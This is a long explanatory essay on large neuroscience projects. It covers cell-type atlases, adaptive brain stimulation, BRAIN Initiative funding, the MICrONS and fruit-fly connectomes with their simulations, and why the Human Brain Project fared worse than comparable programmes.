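1. Researchers break a piece of brain into single cells. Frozen human cells burst too easily, so for human tissue they collect the nuclei instead.
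2. A machine puts each cell into its own droplet with a bead that carries a DNA tag. All the RNA in one droplet gets the same tag, so a sequencing machine can read millions of cells together and software can still tell which cell each piece of RNA came from.
3. The software discards damaged cells and droplets that held two cells. This leaves a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.
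4. A clustering program links each cell to the cells most similar to it, then looks for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside.
5. The program repeats this within each group until the groups stop splitting. It merges any two that differ in too few genes.

The method loses each cell's location, so researchers need a second method to find where the cell types sit in the brain. They cut another brain into thin slices and add fluorescent probes over several rounds. Each gene has its own sequence of bright and dark rounds, so researchers can distinguish hundreds of genes under a microscope using only a few colours.

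The two main atlases appeared in 2023. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues described the mouse brain in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*. They measured gene activity in about 7 million cells, kept the data from 4 million, and used another 4.3 million cells in brain slices to map where each type is found. Siletti, Hodge and colleagues described the human brain in *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, using tissue from about 100 places in the brains of three dead donors.

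| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Cells or nuclei sorted | About 4 million | More than 3 million |
| Broadest groups | 34 | 31 |
| Intermediate groups | 338, then 1,201 | 461 |
| Finest groups | 5,322 | 3,313 |

The table does not show that mice have more types of brain cell than people, because the two teams used different cut-offs for splitting groups of cells and the human sample covered a much smaller share of the brain. A human brain contains roughly 170 billion cells of all kinds, so the team studying human cells read about one in every 57,000 and could easily have missed rare types.

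The mouse atlas took longer than the five years that BRAIN 2025 had allowed for its first censuses, but it covers the whole brain instead of a few regions.

### What counts as a type

The 5,322 groups of mouse cells are useful, but the exact number depends on how different two groups had to be to count as separate. Requiring a larger difference would give fewer groups.

In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (2021), Scala, Kobak and colleagues tested whether such groups correspond to anything besides gene activity. They recorded the electrical behaviour of more than 1,300 neurons, stained them to show their shapes, and read their RNA. The broad families differed clearly in shape and firing, but neighbouring types within a family varied gradually, often with no visible border between them.

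The genetic census is far larger and more systematic than the list of 207 cell types behind Markram's rat cortex model. But for most of its finest groups, researchers don't yet know whether the cells do a different job from those in other groups, which matters to anyone hoping to model a brain from a list of cell types.

### Who uses the census

The Allen Institute, which led much of the work, runs a free website where scientists can upload gene readings from their experiments and match the cells to types in the atlases. Laboratories can then use the same name for the same kind of cell, which was often impossible before.

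Alzheimer's research is one large user of the census. *Integrated multimodal cell atlas of Alzheimer's disease* (Gabitto, Travaglini and colleagues, 2024) compared brain tissue from 84 donors with different amounts of damage, using a reference set of human cell types from the census. Certain inhibitory neurons seemed to disappear early, before most other losses. The team could examine each brain only once, after death, so it inferred the order of events by comparing different people. Still, the result gives researchers a specific group of cells to study that they could not have identified by weighing or scanning the tissue.

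Other laboratories use the census to target particular types of cell. They look for short stretches of DNA that are active in only one type, then put them into a harmless virus that carries a gene into the brain. The gene switches on mainly in the chosen type, and can make those neurons glow or silence them so researchers can see what changes. NIH lists this toolkit, the cell atlases and the wiring maps among the large projects it most wants to sustain.

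### Stimulation that responds to the brain

For decades, doctors have treated Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers steady electrical pulses. But the patient's needs change over the day as drug levels rise and fall, so a setting that relieves stiffness in the morning can cause unwanted movements in the afternoon.

An adaptive stimulator also records from the brain and adjusts the current in response. Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) used BRAIN funding to test one in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*. They first looked in each patient for a signal that tracked the effect of the drugs, and found a fast rhythm that grew stronger when the drugs were working at full strength. The device then lowered the current when the rhythm was strong and raised it when the rhythm was weak.

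Four men each received adaptive and ordinary stimulation in random order, without being told which was on. Adaptive stimulation reduced each man's most troublesome symptom by about half compared with his usual settings, which his doctors had already adjusted as well as they could.

That is a strong design for a very small trial, since each patient served as his own comparison. But three of the four could often guess when the adaptive setting was on, which may have influenced how they rated their symptoms. The approach also took a lot of specialist work for each patient, and four people are too few to show how often it would succeed in ordinary hospitals.

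The evidence is thinner for psychiatric illness. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a pilot study of two people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. An implant detected fear-related activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and responded with stimulation. Symptoms fell meaningfully over a year, and one participant stopped having flashbacks. The study had no comparison group, and Montojo, who heads the Dana Foundation and has been a partner of the BRAIN Initiative for more than a decade, acknowledges that larger studies must confirm the result.

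### What would have existed without the programme

The Neuropixels probe shows why a large programme shouldn't be credited with everything its field achieved while it was running, as its supporters tend to do. The probe is a silicon needle, thinner than a hair, with 960 recording sites, of which researchers can use 384 at a time. *Fully integrated silicon probes for high-density recording of neural activity* (Jun, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and it quickly became one of the most widely used new tools in neuroscience.

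BRAIN 2025 had asked for probes of just this kind. But four private funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Wellcome Trust, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Allen Institute, paid for the original development, which took about $5.5 million. NIH contributed mostly later, through grants for new versions and for laboratories that used the probes. GCaMP6, a glowing protein used in many of the largest recordings, came from a Howard Hughes laboratory in 2013, before NIH awarded its first BRAIN grant. A US intelligence agency paid for much of the mouse wiring map.

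Adaptive stimulation has a similar history. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in advanced Parkinson disease* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2013) had already reported a British trial of a simpler version on eight patients. BRAIN paid for longer tests with better implants, at home as well as in the clinic.

The cell census is harder to credit to the BRAIN Initiative. In *Molecular Architecture of the Mouse Nervous System*, Zeisel, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018) sorted half a million cells into 265 types at the Karolinska Institute, outside the NIH network. The price of reading RNA was falling quickly, and the Allen Institute had its own money and had already begun classifying cells. Without the initiative, somebody would almost certainly still have produced a catalogue of the mouse brain by now.

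I doubt the catalogue would have been the same. NIH's network paid laboratories to agree on common standards and to release data in a form others could combine. A single laboratory competing to publish first gains little from doing either. So BRAIN probably deserves more credit for the census as a shared resource than for the discovery that so many kinds of cell exist. By the same reasoning, the private funders deserve most of the credit for Neuropixels, and NIH deserves some of the credit for how widely laboratories adopted it.

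These judgements rest on the history of individual tools. One better test would be to compare laboratories that narrowly won BRAIN grants with those that narrowly missed, looking at what each group produced over the next ten years. Nobody appears to have published such a study. NIH's counts of projects, papers and tools don't show what scientists would have done with other money.

### More data than theory

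The programme set out to reach a mechanistic understanding of mental function and is still far from achieving it. Scientists can now list the cell types in a mouse's brain and observe activity across a large share of its cortex, but they can only partly explain how the animal recognises a place or decides to leave it.

Critics say the field has collected data much faster than it has developed ideas for interpreting them. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this complaint in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied a simulated copy of an old computer chip as if it were a brain, with three video games as its "behaviours". They had the whole wiring diagram and could record every transistor. They also disabled the transistors one at a time to see what would stop working.

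Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. These transistors did simple, general operations that one game happened to need, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in an animal's brain might conclude that the cells were specialised for one behaviour. The other standard analyses also found real patterns in the data, but they didn't show how the chip works, which engineers already know.

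The test has limits. Engineers designed the chip to keep its functions in separate parts, whereas brains evolved, and some of the methods may work better on a brain than on a processor. Jonas and Kording also ran fairly simple experiments, which a good scientist would have followed up with others. But their result casts doubt on the hope that complete enough recordings will lead to understanding. Partha Mitra had made much the same objection to Yuste's proposal in 2013.

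John Ngai, the programme's director, argued that large projects need not aim at a moonshot when the steps are uncertain. This reasonably answers the criticism that BRAIN should have picked a theory in 2014, because no theory was good enough to justify the money. His argument also fits the Alzheimer's study, whose researchers asked a question that the census's makers did not have to foresee.

It answers the complaint about balance less well. Theory was one of the seven priorities from the start, and it costs far less than a microscope or an atlas. The data also isn't always ready for theorists to use. By the end of 2025 the programme had almost 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) of data in nine unconnected archives, Ngai told the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. Scientists who wanted to compare the genes, wiring and activity of the same kind of cell had to search several archives.

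### Base money and Cures Act money

Congress sets the programme's base funding every year and provides it through ten NIH institutes and centres. The rest of the budget comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which fixed the amount for each year from 2017 to 2026 in advance.

The law provided very uneven amounts from year to year. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) shows $10 million for BRAIN in 2017, $450 million in 2023 and $91 million in 2025, and a total of $1.511 billion over the ten years. According to the same report, legislators like this money because it does not count towards the legal limits on yearly spending, so Congress can provide it without taking anything from other programmes.

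This table gives the budget in millions of dollars. The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October of the year before.

| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The important decision came in 2023, when Congress used a $298 million rise in Cures Act money to cut the programme's base funding by $238 million. The total still went up by $60 million, which made 2023 look like the programme's best year. In 2024 the Cures Act money fell by $278 million, as the law had scheduled, and Congress did not restore the base funding, so the budget dropped by about 40%.

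The Cures Act therefore explains only part of the fall. If Congress had kept base funding at its 2022 level, the 2024 budget would have been $640 million, only 6% below the peak. From 2023 to 2026, the lower base cost the programme about $950 million compared with a flat one.

The further 20% fall in 2025 was also a choice, though a smaller one. Congress passed a bill that kept almost all of NIH at its 2024 funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the one exception was a clause that lowered the Cures Act money to the amounts in the 2016 schedule.

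A cut of this size affects new research most, because many grants last several years and NIH has usually already promised the later payments. NIH also wanted to protect its big shared projects and expand a newer programme on how the brain controls behaviour. Both aims are defensible, but they leave less money for the small teams with untried ideas that the 2014 planners had put at the centre of their design. Moriel Zelikowsky, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, said that NIH no longer had a place for some of the riskier proposals BRAIN used to welcome.

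### The 2025 roadmap

In November 2025, the programme published a plan for its next ten years. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists four priorities:

- joining up the separate data archives, with an AI search tool
- developing treatments that act on specific brain circuits
- studying the human brain, and adapting tools from animals to people
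- using AI to understand neural circuits, and using those circuits to improve AI.

Neuroscientists from outside the programme led the reports of 2014 and 2019. For this plan, Ngai surveyed about 100 researchers who worked for the programme in some capacity and asked them to "dream big". He then showed the combined answers to outside scientists for comment.

Insiders know the tools and the gaps between them, so they would notice problems such as the nine archives first. But they are also less likely to suggest that the programme do less, or stop. J. Anthony Movshon of New York University found the document thoughtful and scientifically reasonable, but vague about how the programme would reach its goals. "It doesn't give you something to argue with," he said. BRAIN 2025, by contrast, gave numbers of neurons and dates that anyone could check.

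Movshon also questioned how much NIH could add in AI, where companies already spend so much. The section on human research had more support. Joshua Sanes, a Harvard neurobiologist, expected human studies to be the most exciting part of basic neuroscience in the coming decade, but he doubted that the United States would achieve the plan's goals in that time if politics didn't change.

By then the programme was losing its leaders. The directors of NIH's institutes for mental health and neurological disorders run it jointly. An acting director had led the mental health institute since June 2024. The Trump administration then removed Walter Koroshetz, the director of the neurological institute, who left in January 2026. At that point acting directors ran 13 of NIH's 27 institutes and centres.

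Eve Marder, who had helped write BRAIN 2025, thought planning ten years ahead might be a waste of time when nobody knew what would happen to science funding the next year. She was talking to colleagues who were struggling to keep their laboratories open.

### A rise in 2026 and a gap in 2027

President Trump had asked Congress to cut NIH's 2026 budget by 40%, but the law he signed on 3 February 2026 gave the agency slightly more than before. BRAIN's budget rose by a third to $429 million. The Cures Act had already scheduled almost all of the increase, and Congress added only $4 million to the program's base funding, as reported in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*.

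A one-third increase in funding won't necessarily pay for a third more grants, because NIH has begun to pay for more of its grants in full at the start instead of year by year. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year normally takes $500,000 from the current budget, but $2.5 million if NIH pays for it all at once. The same budget can therefore start fewer projects of the same size. Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, called the policy "sort of a de facto way of cutting the NIH". The policy contributed to a 37% fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025.

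The Cures Act money ended with fiscal year 2026, which leaves a gap of $195 million. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress to fill it by giving BRAIN $468 million for 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That amount equals the programme's base funding in 2022, so granting the request would in effect reverse the 2023 cut.

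The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill for 2027 on 9 June, by 34 votes to 28. It rejected the president's request to cut NIH's budget by more than 10% and instead added $100 million. But according to a summary by the committee's Democrats, the bill contains no Cures Act money to replace what BRAIN received in 2026.

COSSA, an association that represents social scientists, gives the House bill's figures for each institute in its *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Of the ten institutes and centres that fund BRAIN, only the neurological institute would get an increase, of $62 million. Even if all of it went to BRAIN, it would replace less than a third of the lost $195 million. To replace the rest, the institutes would have to take money from their other research.

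When the Senate's spending committee released its own bill in November, its explanatory statement told agencies to give applicants at least 60 days to apply for most grants, where practicable. On 31 August NIH had announced a new BRAIN programme for teams of three to six investigators, worth around $1 million a year, and given them only 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The programme requires close coordination between investigators, which BRAIN's small separate grants had mostly not required. But a team that has never worked together needs time to design a joint experiment, so a short deadline favours groups that have already designed one.

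Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026. The temporary government funding law was due to expire on 11 December, and Ladyzhets (2026), in *Congress’ latest 2027 budget drafts mention Long COVID and ME*, expected negotiations to run into January, when the newly elected Congress takes office. If base funding stays at $234 million and nothing replaces the Cures Act money, BRAIN will have about a third of its 2023 budget.

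## Simulations built on measured wiring: mouse cortex and the fruit fly

When Peter Dayan called simulating a human brain "radically premature" in 2014, the most obvious gap in knowledge was the wiring. The Blue Brain team had to infer nearly all the connections in its piece of rat cortex from the shapes of the cells. Researchers have since measured the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and of a whole fruit fly brain, and one group has built a working simulation from the fly's wiring. These projects make it possible to test Dayan's objection, at least for small brains.

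### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that neuroscientists should not bother asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme of about $100 million run by the research agency of the US intelligence services, set out to get something close to this. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) described the result.

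All the data come from one mouse. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston showed it videos while a microscope filmed a glowing protein in its excitatory neurons. Over 14 sessions they recorded about 76,000 neurons in four visual areas. They shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where colleagues removed the same piece of brain and cut it into almost 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. Losing several slices in a row could have ruined the map, so people watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices.

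At Princeton, software aligned the images, and artificial neural networks traced each cell from one slice to the next. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. From a sample checked by hand, the team estimated that 96% of the synapses the software marked were real, and that it found 89% of the real ones. To connect wiring with activity, the researchers matched the filmed neurons to the traced ones, using blood vessels and cell positions as landmarks.

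The software has the most trouble with thin axons, which it often cuts short or joins to the wrong cell. By September 2024, people and automatic programs had made just over a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, less than 2% of the 84,035 neurons the team had separated from one another. The map therefore shows the tissue much more completely than it shows which neurons connect to each other.

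### Neurons that respond alike

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to test whether neurons that respond to the same things are more likely to connect. They identified 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from 148 neurons whose axons proofreaders had corrected. They compared these recipients with neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of one of the axons without forming a synapse.

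The connected neurons responded more like the sending neuron than the bystanders did. Neurons that responded to similar things, such as a particular visual pattern, were more likely to connect. Neurons that responded to nearby parts of the visual field were more likely to have branches that ran side by side, but among neurons whose branches were that close, they were no more likely to form synapses.

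Some of these effects are small. Among connected pairs of neurons, the correlation between response similarity and synapse size was only 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. Ding and colleagues think they have underestimated the tendency of neurons with similar responses to connect, because the map is unfinished and some connected pairs must have been counted as unconnected.

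The Blue Brain algorithm placed synapses without any information about what the neurons responded to, so it would not have reproduced a preference that closeness does not explain. The comparison is loose, though, because the Blue Brain model represented the touch area of a very young rat, and this finding came from the visual cortex of an adult mouse.

Ding and colleagues also trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. Similar units became more strongly connected during training, and deleting the connections between them reduced the network's accuracy more than deleting random connections of the same strength. This suggests that the wiring rule is useful for vision, although a network this simple cannot show that a mouse depends on it.

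### Digital twins

The MICrONS mouse watched too few repeated videos for researchers to estimate precisely how similarly its neurons responded. Ding and colleagues got better estimates from a "digital twin", an artificial neural network trained on recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to any video.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built the twin in two stages. They first trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice to learn visual features useful for predicting the activity of about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and adapted the rest of the network to each new mouse. The adapted part uses the mouse's eye movements to estimate what it can see, and accounts for its running and pupil size. It also gives each neuron a position in the visual field and 512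 weights, which determine how the neuron combines the core's features.

With the shared core, the twin needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to match the accuracy of a network trained on more than an hour of data from that mouse alone. It also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos. For the MICrONS mouse, the typical correlation between predicted and real responses ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across sessions, where 1 is the best possible given the noise in the recordings.

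The twin predicts activity impressively well, but it doesn't explain how the cortex produces that activity. A researcher can show the twin a million images but can't switch off one neuron and see how its neighbours change, because the twin's neurons don't connect to one another. Each takes its activity from the shared core, whose parts don't correspond to real cells. Ding and colleagues say they treat the model as "a black box", so anyone who wants an explanation has to understand the twin as well as the cortex.

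Twins are still useful for choosing experiments and finding patterns. The 512 weights contain some information about anatomy, even though the network was given none. Using these weights, Wang and colleagues correctly identified a neuron's cell type, out of 11, 32% of the time, against 9% by chance. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used the MICrONS twin to relate a neuron's connections to the image changes that don't affect its response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) screened more than a million images for each simulated neuron, but listed its reliance on the twin instead of direct experiments as its most important limitation.

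The MICrONS twin also covers only part of the visual system, in a mouse watching a screen with its head fixed. It may not predict the same neurons' activity when the animal is hunting for food.

### The whole brain of a fly

A fruit fly's brain is small enough to map completely. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million electron microscope images of one, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software traced the neurons, and a large community of scientists and volunteers corrected the tracings, partly with technology developed for MICrONS. The brain came from a seven-day-old female, and the map contains 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The map, published in 2024, was the first complete connectome of an adult animal since the roundworm's. The best previous map of a fly's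 brain covered just over 25,000 neurons, according to Pipkin's *Mapping the mind of a fly* (2020).

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. They used one of the simplest kinds of model neuron, called "leaky integrate-and-fire". It adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and it fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. Two equations describe each cell:

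dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the cell's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is its input. The voltage fades over T, which is 20 milliseconds, and the input over τ, which is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each cell it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. Software had predicted each neuron's type from the appearance of its synapses. A cell fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. By these equations, a resting cell needs about 160 excitatory synapses to act at once in order to fire, or fewer if they act repeatedly.

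All the cells follow the same equations with the same constants and differ only in their connections. The team took almost every constant from earlier research on flies and set one itself, the effect of a single synapse. The Blue Brain team, by contrast, had to fit each type of cell separately.

### Testing the simulated fly

Shiu and colleagues first tested the simulation on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis responded every time. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron responded in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

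The researchers then activated 106 cell types one at a time in the simulation to see which would make the motor neuron fire. They did the same in living flies with optogenetics, which uses light to make chosen neurons fire.

| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most cells have nothing to do with the proboscis, so predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative measure is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that did cause extension, with only one false alarm. The result depended somewhat on how strongly the team activated the simulated cells. At four times the firing rate, the model produced five more false alarms.

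In the paper's headline result, experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions the team could test. Without the screen of 106 types, the figure is 84%. A small experiment on drinking had a more even mix of positive and negative predictions. The model identified six neurons that a fly should need to respond to water, and five that respond to water but that the fly could do without. It was right about five of the six and four of the five.

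The model predicted that a group of taste neurons that respond to low levels of salt would suppress feeding. This was surprising because earlier work suggested that these neurons attract flies to food. The model also predicted that bitter taste could stop the response to very sweet food, but that these neurons could not. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

The model also helped explain a result in another circuit, which makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, though the synapse counts alone suggest that both would, and recordings from real flies confirmed the prediction. When the team silenced three inhibitory neurons in the simulation, the second group could activate the grooming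 neuron too, which suggests that those three normally block the second group's effect. Nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly, but the simulation identified three cells an experimenter could silence, whereas a digital twin could have predicted the activity without suggesting which cells to test.

The team had chosen favourable cases. Feeding and grooming are simple reflexes with clear inputs and outputs, and earlier experiments had identified many of the neurons involved. The success rate could be much lower for behaviour that depends on memory or precise timing.

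### What the wiring leaves out

The model's mistakes show some of the information missing from a connectome. The model predicted that one type of neuron, Usnea, was not important for feeding, but in real flies it is. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the connectome doesn't record. These small signalling molecules can act at a distance and change how other neurons respond. In Usnea neurons only, the researchers disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if those neurons had been silenced entirely.

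The model also failed to reproduce the effect of an inhibitory neuron. Its simulated cells do not fire until something activates them, and inhibiting a silent cell changes nothing, whereas a real brain is always active. The model omits the shapes of neurons, the animal's hunger, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

A connectome describes tissue from one dead animal at one moment. Synapses change as an animal learns, but a single map doesn't show how. The connections in Shiu's model stay fixed, so it can't form memories. A single map also can't show which features vary between individuals. Bock's new $19 million project may help with this. He plans to make smaller maps for comparison, at the request of researchers who lack the equipment.

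### Flies with simulated bodies

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called the largest brain map to date. Their researchers had posted an earlier account, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025). The new map contains more than 166,000 neurons (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system*, 2026) and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map Shiu used stops at the brain and cuts off the neurons that carry commands to the rest of the body, which is one reason his team studied the proboscis instead of the legs.

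Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that joined a version of his brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. In March 2026 it demonstrated the simulated fly walking and grooming in a virtual world. Accounts of its accuracy are confusing. Eon's description, in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, puts the original model's accuracy on motor behaviour at 95%, which matches the screen of 106 cell types. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives 91% for the behaviour of the simulated body, but that appears to be the 2024 paper's score for the brain model alone.

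A good test would be to shuffle the connections again. If the simulated fly still walked and groomed normally, the behaviour would be coming from the software that controls the body. The home-made demonstrations that followed the release of the male map suggest that this is a real risk. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined several and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote. The developer of one demonstration, in which a fly seemed to play a music game, admitted that the fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

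### Was simulation premature in 2013?

An older simulation of the same species helps separate the effect of measured wiring from the effect of the fly's small brain. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes a model of 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. Its developers had images of individual neurons but no measured connections, so their software predicted which cells were connected. In the project's first phase, they simulated the brain at rest and compared it with a randomly wired version. Five years later, Shiu and colleagues had measured wiring, so they could ask what a particular neuron did and check the answer in a living fly.

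They ran the model on Brian2, a general-purpose program, with equations that were decades old, so they didn't need a breakthrough in simulation. The work depended on the connectome and on flies bred so that researchers could switch on one type of cell at a time. Without those flies, they could not have tested most of the predictions. This supports the view that tools had to come first.

The dates also show that Dayan was right about the plan he was assessing. The HBP ended a year before the complete fly connectome appeared, and throughout the project the roundworm was the only adult animal whose complete wiring anyone could have simulated.

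One could still argue that Markram had the right idea too early. The fly model shows that a simulation built from measured parts can reproduce simple behaviour and make correct predictions that nobody had built into it. The prediction about the salt-sensing neurons and the rat cortex model's calcium result both count against Frégnac and Laurent's demand that a hypothesis come first.

But the fly model is much stronger evidence for simulation in general than for Markram's version of it. He believed a faithful model needed realistic cell shapes and ion channels, and Shiu's model leaves out both. Such details may matter more in other circuits or in mammals, but the fly model provides no evidence that they do. Unlike the Blue Brain team, Shiu and colleagues also began with behaviours they could measure.

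Wiring alone is not enough either. Shiu and colleagues point to recent recordings from the roundworm in which the wiring poorly predicted how activity spread, probably because so much signalling happens outside synapses. The fly model worked because its wiring was good enough for the circuits the team tested.

The HBP would not have obtained the missing data simply by waiting. Mapping a brain synapse by synapse was once controversial too, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which presented the fly connectome, attributes this largely to a lack of suitable technology. Somebody had to fund that technology while the goal still looked unrealistic. MICrONS was as bold as a simulation project in this respect, but its team could count the slices it had cut and check the synapses it had found.

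The objection still has force for a mouse. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large as the MICrONS sample, so the same five microscopes would need around 250 years to photograph it. Multiplying the programme's $100 million by 500 gives $50 billion. That is probably much too high, because part of the original money was spent inventing methods that the next team could reuse.

More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but proofreading is a harder problem. Bae and colleagues report that an extensive axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and that a full-time proofreader can make about 500 a week. At that rate, correcting the axons of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons by hand would take one person at least 270,000 years. The cost of a whole mouse connectome therefore depends mainly on how well software can be trained to correct its own errors.

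## Why the outcomes differed: two comparison projects

The fly model suggests that neuroscience needed better tools before anyone could simulate a brain, so the HBP probably attempted things in the wrong order. But that doesn't explain why neuroscientists revolted in July 2014, nine months after the project began, when nobody could yet know whether the simulation would work. There are two differences to explain. The HBP lost the trust of its own field almost at once, while the BRAIN Initiative kept it. And after ten years the American programme had produced more for its money, or at least more of what it had set out to make.

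### Six explanations

The journalist Stefan Theil argued in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* that the key difference was that the BRAIN Initiative "does not depend on a single scientific vision". Many teams competed for its grants, so one person's mistake could not make the whole initiative fail. Theil suspected that calling it a moonshot was just clever publicity.

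BRAIN also paid for consortia of many laboratories, as *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience* describes, so the contrast between one vision and many is a little too simple. But NIH chose the consortia through competition, and none of them controlled the rest of the programme.

Theil also pointed to differences in how the two projects were planned. NIH responded to its early critics by letting scientists define the programme in public workshops. In Europe, a secret jury chose the HBP, and three directors then changed its plan.

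Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich who sat on the HBP's mediation committee, told Theil that the HBP was less to blame than the way the EU made its decisions. The Flagships came from a directorate for digital technology that wanted to help European industry, whereas NIH is a biomedical agency used to judging neuroscience.

Others blamed Markram's leadership or his promises. Eilon Vaadia, who directed a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, said, "None of us believe that what he's promised can be done." The worry about promises predates the HBP. In 1961 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warned that big science would bring "a journalistic flavor" into research and reward the spectacular over the perceptive. American officials felt the same pressure. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health,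 told Theil that members of Congress always asked him what the new idea was.

The last explanation is money. BRAIN spent about six times as much as the HBP, which could easily account for BRAIN's larger output but not for the revolt in July 2014. Neither programme had spent enough by then for its results to matter. The EU's first grant to the HBP was about €22 million a year, and NIH's first BRAIN awards totalled $46 million.

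With only two programmes to compare, nearly all of these explanations fit. Two other projects help to narrow them down.

### The other Flagship

The Graphene Flagship is the closest thing to a control for the HBP. The same jury chose it in the same competition, and the same directorate promised it the same sum. Like the HBP, it had to raise about half of its budget from partners. In November 2013, 31 national and regional funders from 24 countries set up a joint scheme to support both Flagships, according to Frégnac and Laurent.

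The Graphene Flagship's purpose was as industrial as the HBP's. Graphene has possible uses in electronics and energy, and European companies risked falling behind Asian rivals such as Samsung. But the Flagship's leaders organised it very differently. A team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden loosely coordinated an open network of universities and companies in 23 countries, and the leaders of all the subprojects sat on the executive board.

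Frégnac and Laurent wrote in 2014 that the graphene project had caused little controversy. A year later Theil found the same, and reported that companies across Europe were rapidly joining. These accounts of the first two years show that the project kept the support of its field, which is much easier than turning a billion euros into useful products.

Even so, the comparison counts against Herz's explanation. The Graphene Flagship also had a secret jury, an industrial motive and a half-funded budget, but it had no revolt, so these were not enough to cause one. The Commission's mistake was more specific: it let the Human Brain Project give nearly all the power to three people and did not insist on the usual checks.

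The two projects had very different problems to solve, so shared governance may not be the main reason their outcomes differed. Graphene researchers were looking for ways to commercialise a material that already existed, and they did not have to fill vast gaps in basic knowledge first. Theil thought this was perhaps more important than how they ran the project.

Sharing power through a board may also have been easier for the graphene project partly because its work was easy to divide. A team working on graphene batteries can disagree with a team working on sensors, and both can carry on. A brain simulation, however, has to combine everyone's work in one model, so a dispute over the plan affects the whole project.

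The comparison also doesn't show that the computing directorate was entirely blameless, because graphene fitted comfortably into a technology programme and neuroscience did not. The HBP's directors cut the part of the neuroscience that fitted worst. A proper test of governance would need a large brain research project with shared control, and some of the HBP's critics started one.

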